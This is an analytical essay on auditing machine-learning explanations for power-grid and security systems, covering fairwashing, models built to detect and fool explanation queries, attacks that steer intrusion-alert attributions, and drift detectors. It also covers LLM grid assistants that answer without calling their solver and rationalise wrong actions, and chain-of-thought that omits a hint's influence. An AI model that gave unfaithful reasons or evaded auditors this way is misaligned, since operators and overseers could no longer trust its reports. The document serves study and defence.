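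| District | Demand | Hospital | Income | Decision | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 MW | No | Low | Disconnect | No hospital, and demand above 30 MW |
| B | 40 MW | Yes | Low | Keep on | Has a hospital |
| C | 38 MW | No | High | Keep on | Demand below 45 MW |

Each reason is true of its own district, but the reasons for A and C contradict each other. C has no hospital and needs more than 30 MW, so A's rule would disconnect it. A needs less than 45 MW, so C's rule would keep it connected.

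A more careful supplier would have avoided the contradiction by using 39 MW as the threshold in both reasons. The auditor can then resubmit district C with its demand set to 40 MW. If the tool still keeps C on, A and C get opposite decisions despite being identical in everything the supplier admits to using, so no rule based only on demand and hospitals can produce both decisions.

Le Merrer and Trédan call two queries an incoherent pair if they match on every declared input but get different outputs. They prove that a model has at least one such pair if it uses an undeclared input, and none if it doesn't. The proof assumes a fixed model, so an update between two queries could produce a pair even if the model uses only declared inputs. A pair also shows only that some undeclared input matters. To find out whether a particular input matters, such as income, the auditor has to change that input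 and nothing else.

The test compares decisions, so it works even when the supplier sends SHAP charts, which contain no rule that another chart could contradict. But it works only if the supplier has already said which inputs the tool uses.

### How many queries it takes

Le Merrer and Trédan tried this on 30 small neural networks trained on the German Credit data, treating employment, sex, age and foreign status as the inputs to hide. Swapping all four between real applicants changed the decision in 4.25% of pairs. At that rate, 107 random pairs give a 99% chance of finding an incoherent one. Swapping only the input that records sex changed 0.27% of decisions, which raises the number to about 1,700. (The paper gives 160 and 2,555 pairs, but these correspond to 99.9% confidence.)

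They conclude that detection is impractical for an isolated user. That seems right for a loan applicant, but a utility could easily send 107 queries. Also, nobody had built these networks to discriminate, and stronger bias is easier to find. Suppose the load-shedding tool keeps power on in 90% of richer districts but only 60% of otherwise identical poorer ones, and never favours a poorer district over its richer counterpart. Changing income alone then reverses the decision in 30% of pairs, so testing 13 pairs gives a 99% chance of finding at least one reversal.

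The supplier can still limit the number of queries or block a customer who sends unusual ones. Before signing the contract, a utility would benefit from negotiating its right to query the model.

Checking whether an explanation is accurate can take far more data than finding an undeclared input. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, treat an explanation as a simple rule meant to hold within a region around the case. The auditor pools many cases with their decisions and explanations, and counts how often the decisions inside a region break its rule. This works only if several cases fall in the same region. They prove that smaller regions require more cases, and argue that regions in practice are often too small for any audit of this kind. With 30 independent inputs, for example, a region that covers the middle half of each input's values contains about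 one case in a billion.

The theorem assumes yes/no decisions and an auditor who receives random cases and cannot choose them. It doesn't cover SHAP, which doesn't define a region. The result is discouraging for customers who pool the explanations they happen to receive. A utility that can choose its queries is better off because it can test cases inside the region directly, provided the supplier discloses the region's boundaries.

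*XAudit* (2022) reports that honest explanations significantly reduced the average number of queries an audit needed in its experiments, but it leaves incorrect explanations to future research.

### Fairwashing

A supplier can also offer one simple model as an explanation of the whole system. Using this or any other explanation to make a biased model look fair is called fairwashing. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) wrote software to search for short rule lists that agree with a biased model as often as possible while showing less bias. They measured bias as the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions.

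On census income data, the original model had a gap of 13 percentage points. The best substitute agreed with it on 90.8% of people but had a gap of 5.8 points. An auditing tool that ranks inputs by importance placed gender second in the original model and last in the substitute. On reoffending data, the gap fell from 17 points to 8, but the substitute agreed with the model on only 74.8% of people, and that low agreement should make an auditor suspicious.

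Explaining one person's decision was even easier. For every rejected woman they examined in the income data, Aïvodji and colleagues found a substitute that agreed with the rejection and showed no gap among similar people. A follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), found that such substitutes also worked for people outside the group they had been fitted to, and even for other models.

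If a supplier uses a substitute model to hide a whole system's bias, the substitute's errors form a pattern that an auditor can look for. Suppose the load-shedding tool keeps power on in 90 of 100 richer districts and 60 of 100 poorer ones, and the supplier wants a substitute that keeps it on in 75 of each. The substitute has to disconnect at least 15 richer districts that the tool keeps on, and keep on at least 15 poorer ones that the tool disconnects. It can therefore agree with the tool on at most 85% of districts, and its errors favour poorer districts and harm richer ones. An honest simplification with the same accuracy would tend to make similar errors in both groups.

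*Washing The Unwashable* (Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a test called FRAUD-Detect. The auditor collects the decisions people received, runs the substitute on the same people, and calculates how often it errs against those decisions in each group. If the two groups' error rates differ by more than a threshold, the test flags fairwashing. The auditor needs no access to the original model. On COMPAS, when the original model was a random forest, halving the gap shown by a substitute decision tree quadrupled the measured difference in error rates.

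Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues also considered a supplier who knows about the test. One of their models had a true gap of 21.4 points. With a threshold of 0.2, the supplier could pass the test with a substitute that showed no gap. With a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap that passed was 10.7 points, so a supplier could still hide half the bias, although the researchers call the test robust. A lower threshold would let the supplier hide less but would raise more false alarms, because honest substitutes also make somewhat different errors in different groups.

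Their theorem states that if the original model has a gap, completely eliminating fairwashing is impossible. It assumes yes/no decisions, two groups, and a substitute that never overstates the gap. The reasoning is easiest to follow when the substitute's error rates are the same in both groups:

$$\text{gap}_{\text{substitute}}=\text{gap}_{\text{model}}\times(T-F)$$

*T* is the share of the model's favourable decisions that the substitute reproduces, and *F* is the share of unfavourable decisions that it turns into favourable ones. If *T* is 0.9 and *F* is 0.1, a gap of 30 points shrinks to 24 without anyone intending it, so a modest understatement does not prove dishonesty. A substitute can still show the full gap if it copies the model exactly or if its errors cancel out within each group, so "impossible" is too strong.

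An auditor can also compare the decisions with district incomes directly, so FRAUD-Detect is useful mainly for judging whether the supplier tried to hide the gap.

### What an honest attribution leaves open

Even a supplier who runs SHAP correctly on the real model may tell the auditor little about how that model behaves. Suppose a model predicts the risk of instability from one generator's output. The generator is at 100 MW, and the background data has two cases, at 0 and 200 MW.

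| Generator output | Risk, model P | Risk, model Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 MW | 10% | 10% |
| 50 MW | 20% | 40% |
| 100 MW (now) | 30% | 30% |
| 150 MW | 40% | 20% |
| 200 MW | 10% | 10% |

With one input, the SHAP value is the prediction minus the background average, so it is +20 points for both models. But if the predictions are linear between these values, 10 MW more would raise the risk to 32% in model P and lower it to 28% in model Q. An operator can't tell from the score whether raising or lowering the generator's output would reduce the risk.

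Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version. It covers every attribution method whose scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the background average, and which scores an input on its own when the inputs don't interact. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both qualify. Pick any two ways the model might respond to one input near the present case. If an auditor has only the attribution, then

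$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

The auditor is testing for one of the two responses. Sensitivity is the guaranteed rate at which the auditor recognises that response when it is present, and specificity is the guaranteed rate at which the auditor rejects it when it is absent. The sensitivity and specificity of a coin toss also add up to 1.

The theorem requires that the input vary continuously, that some background data lie outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the model come from a family flexible enough to behave differently near the present case than further away. Neural networks are usually flexible enough, but linear models aren't, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

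This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't rule out good performance on the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight data sets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments, both at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output and at identifying inputs that had little effect. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but they also failed in many cases.

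They propose changing the input and querying the model again instead. In the example, one query at 110 MW is enough to distinguish P from Q. The general guarantee requires a known limit on how steeply the output can change. Suppose an auditor wants to catch at least 90% of effects in which moving an input by up to 5% changes the output by 1%. Their formula requires five queries for one input and roughly 20,000 for ten inputs that vary together. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of inputs, but at one second per answer, 20,000 queries take less than six hours, which is feasible for an audit of a few important inputs.

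### How much access each remedy needs

| What the auditor gets | What it can establish | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions and explanations for cases as they arise | Gaps between groups, and some contradictions | A new false reason for each case |
| Freely chosen queries | The effect of any input the auditor can change | Behaviour that no query happens to trigger |
| A rerun of the explanation method on the auditor's own data | Whether the supplier ran the method properly and chose fair background data | A model that treats explanation queries differently |
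| The model's weights | All of the above, with no query limit | A different model in service |
| A cryptographic proof | That one fixed model produced both the decision and the explanation | A fixed model that someone trained to mislead |

The weights are the most useful of these for a technical audit. With them, the auditor can calculate the model's exact slope at the present case, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove is a reliable guide to the effect of small enough changes in the input. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors of complex models need this kind of access, or even the training data. Suppliers are likely to resist sharing the weights because they are valuable property, so a way to check explanations without revealing the weights would be useful.

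### Proving that the explanation came from the model

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) offers such a method, using zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. The supplier first publishes a commitment, a short string calculated from the model's weights. The string reveals nothing about the weights, and the supplier can't later find different weights that match it. The model's general structure is public.

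For each case, the supplier returns a decision, a LIME explanation and a proof. A dishonest supplier could keep redrawing LIME's randomly altered copies of the case until the explanation looked harmless. ExpProof prevents this by generating the copies from the sum of a secret number the supplier committed to earlier and a number the auditor sends with the case, so neither side can control the result. The proof confirms that the committed model gave the answers for those copies and that the linear explanation is close to the best possible fit.

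This stops the bouncer's trick because the supplier can't invent a new model for each decision. For standard LIME, creating a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes on a server with 64 processors, and checking it took about 0.12 seconds. A version that first finds the nearest case with the opposite decision and explains the model there took nearly five minutes per proof.

These times are for very small models. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units and at most 23 inputs, so fewer than 1,000 parameters, and the random forests had five or six trees. A table-based load-shedding tool might be that small, but a network with millions of parameters would presumably take much longer. Even 1.5 minutes is too slow for many control-room alarms, though it would be fine for a later audit.

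A valid proof shows that the supplier ran LIME correctly on the committed model, but not that LIME's straight line describes the model well or that the model is sound. Yadav and colleagues point out that a supplier could train a model to make biased decisions and still produce harmless explanations, and that ruling this out would also require a proof of the training. The models that Slack and colleagues built to fool LIME would probably pass too, since each is a single fixed model that includes the part that recognises explanation queries. An auditor might spot a separate query detector in the model's public structure, but not one that training had blended into the rest of the network.

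ExpProof also lets the supplier keep LIME's settings secret as long as it commits to them. An auditor should insist on seeing them, because a supplier could commit to a neighbourhood that hides the problem.

### Trust scores

A utility without a cryptographer might prefer a single number. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, propose a trust score that averages two measures. Robustness is near 1 if the explanation barely changes when they add a little noise to the inputs. Fidelity is a deletion test, supposed to give a result near 1 if the highest-ranked inputs really drive the prediction. Here the researchers replace the top *k* inputs with their averages:

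$$F_k=1-\frac{|f(x)-f(x_{\setminus k})|}{|f(x)|}$$

The formula does the opposite of what it is meant to do. If replacing the top inputs changes nothing, the fraction is zero and fidelity is a perfect 1. An explanation that always named three inputs the model ignores would get perfect scores for robustness and for fidelity on those inputs.

This affects their results, which come from data on malnutrition in Madagascar. For their neural network, LIME had a fidelity of 0.984 when they replaced its top three inputs. They conclude that those inputs were important, but by their formula, replacing them changed the prediction by only 1.6% on average. LIME's trust score for this network was 0.81 and SHAP's was 0.73. Subtracting each fidelity from 1 corrects the direction and reverses the order, with trust scores of 0.43 for LIME and 0.47 for SHAP.

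The robustness measure can rate an empty explanation as perfectly stable. For some cases, SHAP gave every input a score of zero, and the researchers added a tiny constant to each score so that the calculation would run. This turns an empty explanation into a perfectly even one, which doesn't change if SHAP still gives all zeros after they add noise. The researchers recognise that such explanations are uninformative and warn that a model with near-perfect accuracy can still have worthless explanations.

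Correcting the formula would not be enough, because high stability can make up for low fidelity in an average. A supplier who gave the same false reason for every decision would score at least 0.5 on the corrected scale. That is higher than three of the six combinations of model and explanation method scored in the main experiment, where the researchers weren't trying to deceive anyone.

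## Input changes that alter the explanation but not the decision

An explanation can mislead even when the supplier is honest and the model is well audited, if an outsider alters the data the model reads. Intrusion detection is a natural place to look for this because outsiders already write part of the data. An intrusion detection system monitors network traffic, or the readings and commands in an industrial control system, and raises an alert when something resembles an attack. The analyst sees the alert, often with an attribution showing which features of the traffic caused it.

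Intruders who cannot avoid triggering an alert can still benefit if its explanation is wrong. Suppose a detector on a substation network raises an alert because commands are arriving from an unfamiliar address. If the explanation attributes the alert to traffic volume instead, the analyst may assume that a backup is running late and close the alert. Mia and Pritom (2025) warn in *Explainable but Vulnerable* that a manipulated explanation can lead an analyst to mistake malicious activity for harmless activity, even when the alert is correct.

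### Slope and value

A gradient explanation, such as a saliency map, depends on the model's slope, whereas the decision depends on its value. A tiny change in the input can leave the value almost where it was and still transform the slope. Take the function

$$f(x)=x+0.01\sin(1000x),\qquad f'(x)=1+10\cos(1000x)$$

The function's graph looks like a straight line because the ripple is too fine to see. At *x* = 0 the slope is 11. At *x* = π/1000, or about 0.00314, the output is higher by the same 0.00314, but the slope is −9. An analyst who read the slope would conclude at the first point that raising *x* makes the alarm score climb steeply, and at the second that it makes the score fall, even though the two points differ by less than most sensor errors.

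In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou introduced this kind of manipulation by making barely visible changes to 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly. The labels stayed the same and the network's confidence hardly changed, but the explanations changed greatly. In one case, the network still recognised a trailer truck, but the explanation highlighted a cloud above it. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three explanation methods tested to manipulate, but it could still be manipulated.

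They point out that the explanation method works correctly in such cases. Both slopes in the example above are correct, so both explanations are faithful at their own inputs. The mistake is to assume that a slope at one point describes the points around it.

Explanations can change without an attacker. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly shifted every pixel up or down by a small amount, fewer than 30% of the thousand highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top thousand. The overall shape of the highlighted area changed much less, so the difference would look smaller to a person studying a photograph than that percentage suggests. It would matter more to an analyst who reads only the top three items on a list.

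Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can also choose the new explanation. They altered a picture of a dog so that its explanation closely matched that of a cat picture, without changing how the network classified it. They repeated the test with 100 images for each of six explanation methods, and no classification changed. In another example, the explanation displayed the words "this explanation was manipulated".

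Linear models don't have this problem because their slope is the same everywhere. Their SHAP scores change only in proportion to changes in the inputs. On the nine-bus network, for example, raising generator 2 by 10 MW and lowering generator 3 by 5.9 MW leaves the predicted flow unchanged and shifts each score by 3.6 MW.

The number of inputs matters too. In a simple non-linear model that Ghorbani and colleagues analyse, changing every input by a fixed small amount has a larger relative effect on the slope when there are more inputs. If the weights are all about equal, the effect grows with the square root of the number of inputs. An attacker's changes would then have about 62 times as large a relative effect for a photograph made up of 150,000 numbers as for a traffic record with 39. Such attacks may therefore be weaker in intrusion detection than results on photographs suggest.

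### The same trick against SHAP

Most intrusion detection studies use SHAP, which doesn't rely on the slope at the actual input. It relies on the model's output when some inputs come from background data, and those outputs can change while the real one stays fixed. Suppose a detector reads two features, A and B, and someone alters both slightly:

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
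| Alarm score, both features from background data | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Alarm score, only A at its actual value | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Alarm score, only B at its actual value | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Alarm score, both at their actual values | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| SHAP value of A | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| SHAP value of B | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The alert is equally strong in both columns and the SHAP values add up to 0.8 each time, but nearly all of that total now comes from A. This can only happen if the model's output changes steeply in response to small changes in the mixed cases in the second and third rows. Those cases may be unrealistic inputs that nobody has tested the model on.

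### Smoothing the explanation or the model

Dombrowski and colleagues trace the weakness of gradient explanations to curvature. Consider all the inputs that give the same output as the present one. They form a surface, and the slope always points straight out of it. If the surface bends sharply, a short step along it turns the slope a long way. For a smooth network they prove that

$$\lVert h(p)-h(p_0)\rVert\le|\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p,p_0)$$

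Here *h* is the slope scaled to length 1, *p* and *p*<sub>0</sub> are two inputs with the same output, *d* is the distance between them along the surface, and *λ*<sub>max</sub> is the largest curvature nearby. Many neural networks consist of flat pieces that meet at kinks, where the curvature is unbounded. Rounding the kinks makes the curvature bounded.

Dombrowski and colleagues propose calculating the explanation from a rounded copy of the network and leaving the original to make the decisions. This recovered the original explanations of manipulated images for every explanation method they tried. SmoothGrad, an older technique, gives similar protection by averaging the slopes at many slightly noisy copies of the input, but needs 10 to 50 calculations where the rounded copy needs one. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed explanation directly. The researchers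 tried this and could still manipulate the explanations from both techniques, though it was substantially harder than manipulating ordinary explanations.

Smoothing stops the manipulation from working, but it makes the explanation wrong about tiny changes in the input. Averaging the rippled function's slope over random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 gives a value between 0.89 and 1.11 for every *x*. Yet raising *x* from 0 to 0.001 increases the output by 0.0094, nine times what a slope of 1 predicts. The smoothed explanation is right about large changes (raising *x* by 0.1 adds 0.095). Operators mostly make large changes, so smoothing is usually a good choice, as long as they know whether the explanation they see has been smoothed.

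Ghorbani and colleagues suggest changing the model instead, by training it to be less non-linear or by sorting its inputs into coarse steps. A smoother model removes the mismatch between model and explanation, but it could lose accuracy where the real system has sharp limits, such as when a relay trips at a set current.

### What happened on security data

Mia and Pritom tested six published attacks on explanations using four data sets, which covered phishing, malware, network intrusion and fraudulent shopping sites. Four of the attacks require a dishonest builder or auditor because they change the model or SHAP's background data. These generally worked. The other two, which change only the input being explained, mostly failed.

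One of the two attacks hardly changed the order of the features. The rank correlation between the old and new lists, which is 1 for identical orders, never fell below 0.92. The attack also produced feature values far outside the normal range. The other attack succeeded in 4 of 50 cases on the shopping data and in none on the other three datasets, although its inventors had reported a success rate of at least 97.5% on malware. Even in the successful case that Mia and Pritom illustrate, the rank correlation was 0.975, and the altered input included a website domain name with a fractional number of characters.

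This is encouraging but weak evidence of safety. Mia and Pritom had to rebuild the second attack without the original code, and they ran the first for as few as 20 rounds of search on neural networks. An attacker who searched longer might do better. Mia and Pritom's models also had only 8 to 29 inputs after processing, which fits the expectation that small records give an attacker less room to manipulate the explanation.

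*Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) reports larger shifts. The researchers altered 100 records from each of three data sets and counted how many of the ten most important features stayed in the top ten:

| Data set | Source of the traffic | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-IIoT | Sensors for water level, acidity, flame and others | 80% | 85% |
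| BoT-IoT | Simulated smart-home devices | 45% | 85% |
| N-BaIoT | Nine commercial devices with real malware | 32% | 43% |

The attack was DeepFool, which looks for the smallest input change that flips a decision. The averages therefore mix cases in which the decision flipped with cases in which it held. An explanation should change when the decision flips, so these figures probably overstate how far an attacker could shift the explanation while keeping the alert.

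LIME's more stable lists also don't prove that its explanations are better. In a separate test on the smart-home data, the researchers added a feature unrelated to the attacks, and LIME ranked it first after DeepFool's changes.

Only the Edge-IIoT figures come from anything like industrial equipment, and even those describe network messages from inexpensive sensors on a test network. Ghosh, Meshram and colleagues altered data from a real water plant, SWaT, in *FEVA-ICS*, but their aim was to change the detector's decisions. Sánchez Collado (2026) worked with substation equipment in *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids* and studied how explanations help attackers. Sánchez Collado also argues that findings from general benchmarks do not transfer directly to such systems. None of these studies uses substation or water-plant data to measure how much an attacker can change an alert's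 explanation without changing the alert.

### Explanation drift as a detector

If a manipulated explanation looks unusual, a defender can watch for unusual explanations. The defender stores the attributions from a period of normal operation, separately for each type of alert, and measures how far each new one lies from them. A simple distance is

$$D=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{|\phi_j-\mu_j|}{s_j}$$

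where *φ*<sub>*j*</sub> is the new score for feature *j*, *μ*<sub>*j*</sub> and *s*<sub>*j*</sub> are the average and spread of the stored scores, and *d* is the number of features. Suppose that alerts about unauthorised commands normally give 0.50 to the sender's address, 0.30 to the command type and 0.05 to traffic volume, each with a spread of 0.05. A new alert gives them 0.10, 0.30 and 0.45. The total is still 0.85, so the alert looks as strong as ever. But two of the scores are eight spreads away from normal, and *D* is 5.3, when ordinary alerts of this type would average about 0.8.

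In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to reproduce the SHAP values of unaltered malicious traffic, and flagged any record whose values it reproduced badly. The traffic came from 105 household and office-type devices. The detector missed 52, 96 and 0 of the 10,000 altered records for each of three attacks, and wrongly flagged 45 of 10,000 unaltered records.

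Two other studies measured how much the explanation of a record changed after an attack. *Detecting Adversarial Manipulation in Intrusion Detection Systems through Explainable AI Attribution Drift*, an undated master's project by Khidr, used records from a computer network and from individual machines. *Detecting adversarial evasion in deep learning intrusion detection systems using explainable AI*, by Maseno, Sun and Wang (2026), used network traffic with nine kinds of attack. The usual measure of success is the AUC, the chance that the detector gives a random altered case a higher score than a random normal one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

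| Study | Basis for comparison | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Stored normal explanations | 0.999 |
| Khidr | The same record before the attack | 0.998–1.000 |
| Maseno and colleagues, 100 records | The same record before the attack | 0.75–0.88 |
| Maseno and colleagues, 2,000 records | The same record before the attack | 0.70–0.73 |

### What the near-perfect scores measured

Of the three tests, only Khidr's held the decision fixed, and it did so in all 500 cases of every configuration. But a defender never has the unaltered version of a manipulated record. A defender who did could detect the tampering by comparing the two records, without any explanation. Khidr's baseline was the drift between clean explanations, which was close to zero, so almost any alteration would have stood out.

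The shifts were also tiny. Khidr reports average cosine distances between 0.0001 and 0.0004. If an explanation is an arrow with one coordinate per feature, the attack turned it by roughly one or two degrees. An analyst would almost certainly have seen the same reasons in the same order. The near-perfect AUC thus shows that software can detect a change too small to mislead anyone, but not whether it could detect a misleading change among the ordinary variety of alerts.

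In their 100-record test, Maseno and colleagues counted a record as adversarial only if the attack had changed the model's prediction. They labelled altered records that kept their prediction as normal, so their detector was trained to treat the kind of manipulation this section covers as normal. Their lower scores are still informative because the explanations of the normal and adversarial records visibly overlapped. Part of the drop in scores from the small sample to the large one comes from using a simpler detector on the large one. With the simpler detector on both samples, the AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.70 for one model and from 0.75 to 0.73 for the other.

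That leaves Sharma and colleagues, whose comparison with stored explanations is the one a control room could use. Their attacks aimed to change the classifier's decisions, and the explanations moved a long way as a result. The time between packets, for instance, rose from 33rd to 2nd or 4th place among 39 features. An attacker who wanted to keep the alert and change one or two reasons might cause a much smaller disturbance. (Their table also gives identical importance scores for two different attacks on every one of the 39 features, which looks like a copying error.)

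None of the three studies tested an attacker who knew about the drift detector, as Maseno and colleagues acknowledge. Such an attacker would aim for an explanation that is already common for that type of alert. Suppose high-traffic alerts have two usual causes, late backups and intruders copying files. An intruder would gain most by making the copying look like a late backup, and the resulting explanation would match one the defender has stored as normal. Storing normal explanations separately for each cause would not help, because the analyst relies on the explanation to identify the cause. The detector does limit the attacker to familiar explanations, which gives some protection where each type of alert has only one usual cause.

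### Ordinary changes and false alarms

Explanations can also drift without an attack. In *E2D2*, Nugraha and Bauschert used explanation drift to detect any lasting change in network traffic, harmless or not. Their system summarises the explanations of 500 records at a time and compares the summary with a reference. They simulated two harmless changes, a gradual equipment upgrade and a sudden shift in user behaviour, and two changes involving attacks. The harmless changes were easier to detect, with AUCs of 0.91 and 0.96, compared with 0.85 and 0.77 for those involving attacks.

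These are successes for their purpose. For a defender who took drift as a sign of manipulation, the first two would be false alarms. A power company would see many such changes, such as a new substation gateway or emergency switching during a storm, when staff have the least time to investigate. Updating the stored explanations after each change would help, but a patient attacker could then shift them gradually.

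Even in periods with no simulated change, the best version of the system raised 45 alarms per 100 summaries. Raising the threshold and requiring three suspicious summaries in a row reduced this to 30. A new summary begins every 250 records, so at one record a second there would be about 346 summaries a day and, at the lower rate, about 100 false alarms. A method that monitored the traffic data directly, without explanations, raised fewer false alarms (25 per 100) and was slightly more accurate overall, although the explanations did identify which features had changed.

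Sharma and colleagues report a far lower rate, 0.45%. In a control room that handles 200 alerts a day, that would mean about one false flag a day. But manipulated explanations are presumably rare. If one alert in 10,000 is manipulated, the detector would raise about 45 false flags for each correct one. Cutting false flags to one a week in that control room would require a rate of 0.07%, about a sixth of what the detector achieved in a controlled test.

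Whether staff could handle one flag a day depends on how they have to respond. If each flag starts a security investigation, one a day is too many, and attackers could deliberately trigger more. Ghosh and colleagues treat exhausting operators with false alerts as an attacker's goal in its own right. If the attribution is only withdrawn and the analyst checks the raw traffic instead, one flag a day takes a few minutes. This second use is easier to defend, since an unusual explanation may be a poor one whatever caused it. Attributions at the water plants often named the wrong component even without tampering.

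A simpler check needs no stored explanations. The analyst's software can recalculate the attribution for several copies of the record, each with noise no larger than normal measurement error, and show only the reasons that persist across the copies. The rippled function would fail this check immediately. An explanation steered into a stable region would pass, so the analyst still needs to check the raw data. On an industrial system, physical rules like the one for the water tank make this easier, because an attacker who alters one reading to change the stated reason may have to alter others to match.

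## Language-model assistants that explain grid decisions in words

A language-model assistant explains its advice in sentences that may describe what produced the advice, or may only be what a competent engineer would write to accompany similar advice. An auditor can rerun the calculation behind a SHAP score to look for an error, but no formula connects the assistant's sentences to its advice.

### From a request to a report

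Two prototypes with almost the same name show how these assistants work. In Jin, Kim and Kwon's *GridMind* (2025), an engineer types a request, such as to solve a 118-bus test grid. The language model identifies the network, plans the steps and calls a conventional power-flow solver. Software then checks whether the solver found a solution and whether voltages and flows are within their limits. The model writes a report from the stored results. The model's instructions forbid it to invent solver output.

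GridMind also analyzes contingencies, meaning the loss of a line or another piece of equipment. It removes one piece of equipment at a time, solves the network again and lists the outages that would do the most damage. The language model ranks the outages itself, weighing overloaded lines against low voltages and disconnected customers.

*Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes an assistant, unrelated to GridMind, for studying whether a new power plant or large load can connect to the grid. Its language model can choose among eleven tools and make up to five rounds of calls. A connection request goes through up to four kinds of simulation, and ordinary code approves or rejects it by comparing the results with fixed limits. The language model only puts the decision into words. When Grid-Mind rejects a connection, the output therefore includes the failed check, which is produced outside the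 language model. GridMind has no such record for its ranking of outages.

### Numbers, log and narrative

A report from either assistant contains or comes with three things that an operator could take for the explanation. The solver's numbers describe the grid. The call log records the instructions the assistant sent to the solver. The narrative is the model's account of what the results mean and why one option is better than another.

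| What the operator sees | What the studies tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Solver's numbers | Whether GridMind solved the 118-bus grid | Correct with all six language models |
| Log of calls | Whether Grid-Mind chose the right tool, or rightly chose none | 42 of 50 requests (84%) |
| Narrative | Faithfulness not tested in either study | None |

The perfect score for the numbers is unsurprising, since the same solver did the arithmetic each time. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, working alone on versions of the 118-bus grid, was wrong about the power flow on a line by an average of 68 MW. With a solver, the average error was less than 0.002 MW.

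GridMind's contingency rankings were less consistent. Five of the six language models listed the same five critical lines and a worst overload of 137%. GPT-5 Mini replaced one of those lines with another and reported 165%. Jin and colleagues attribute this to differences in the models' design and training. But if losing the line that only GPT-5 Mini listed does cause a 165% overload, the other five models all missed the worst outage. An ordinary program that tried every outage and sorted the results could show which ranking is correct.

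The log is most useful when it shows that the assistant answered without running a calculation. During development of Grid-Mind, someone asked how much load bus 14 could take. The language model, DeepSeek-R1, answered about 127 MW without calling the solver, but the true limit was 3.9 MW. Nothing in the answer's wording revealed the mistake, but the log contained no calculation. Shamseldein also saw the assistant cite "historical studies" that were its own earlier runs in the same conversation. The figures were correct, but they weren't the independent support that the text implied.

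One of GridMind's sample reports shows how a narrative can be wrong even when its numbers are correct. The report gives demand as 4,242 MW and generation as 3,868.4 MW, a gap of 373.6 MW. It suggests that the software may have scaled the loads differently or left out a variable for disconnected demand. A simpler explanation is that the generation total left out a generator. The report lists 53 generators, while the paper lists 54 for this grid, and the solver software stores the slack generator separately. The model presented its suggestions as possibilities, but an engineer who followed them would check the loads first.

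The same report calls the grid lightly loaded because no line carries more than 3.97% of its limit. Yet the contingency results for this grid include an overload of 137% after a single outage. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless the studies used different line limits. Checking each figure against its own solver run would not reveal the conflict.

### The closest measurement on a grid task

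No study of a grid assistant appears to have measured whether its explanations are faithful. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) reviewed such assistants in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* and found that they often display their reasoning steps and tool calls. Most of the studies did not test the quality of these explanations with users, and Al-Refai and colleagues warn that the displayed steps may not be faithful or complete.

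*Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) provides the closest measurement. A conventional program tracked electricity demand in Germany and adjusted generation, and a language model wrote a sentence explaining each action. For each of three language models, the researchers selected 20 actions that went in the wrong direction, meaning that demand was about to move the other way and the program's own calculations favoured an opposite action. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified 16 of the 20 wrong actions, and Gemini justified 19. The sentences described the actions as saving money, smoothing demand or following the forecast, and their numbers were correct.

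These rates probably overstate the problem. Raval and colleagues call them upper bounds because they asked the model why the program had chosen the action, which implied there was a good reason, and told it to focus on practical implications instead of the mathematics. They also have no full record of how they selected the 20 cases, and the language models are now old. They did not test whether the sentences would fool an operator.

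The experiment tested whether a language model would object to a bad action, not whether it could faithfully explain what had caused the action. The program chose actions by calculating a score for each one, but the language model never received those scores, so it could have given the real reason only by luck. A utility that adds a language model to an existing optimiser will have the same problem unless it also gives the model the optimiser's comparison of the options.

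### Stated reasons that omit the real driver

Stronger evidence about faithfulness comes from outside the power sector, where researchers can plant an influence on a model's answer and check whether its explanation mentions it. In one test from Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their step-by-step reasoning gave other reasons for the choice.

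Those models wrote out their reasoning only because the prompt asked them to. In 2025, Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. The researchers asked each question with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it:

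$$\text{disclosure rate}=\frac{\text{answers changed by the hint whose reasoning acknowledges it}}{\text{all answers changed by the hint}}$$

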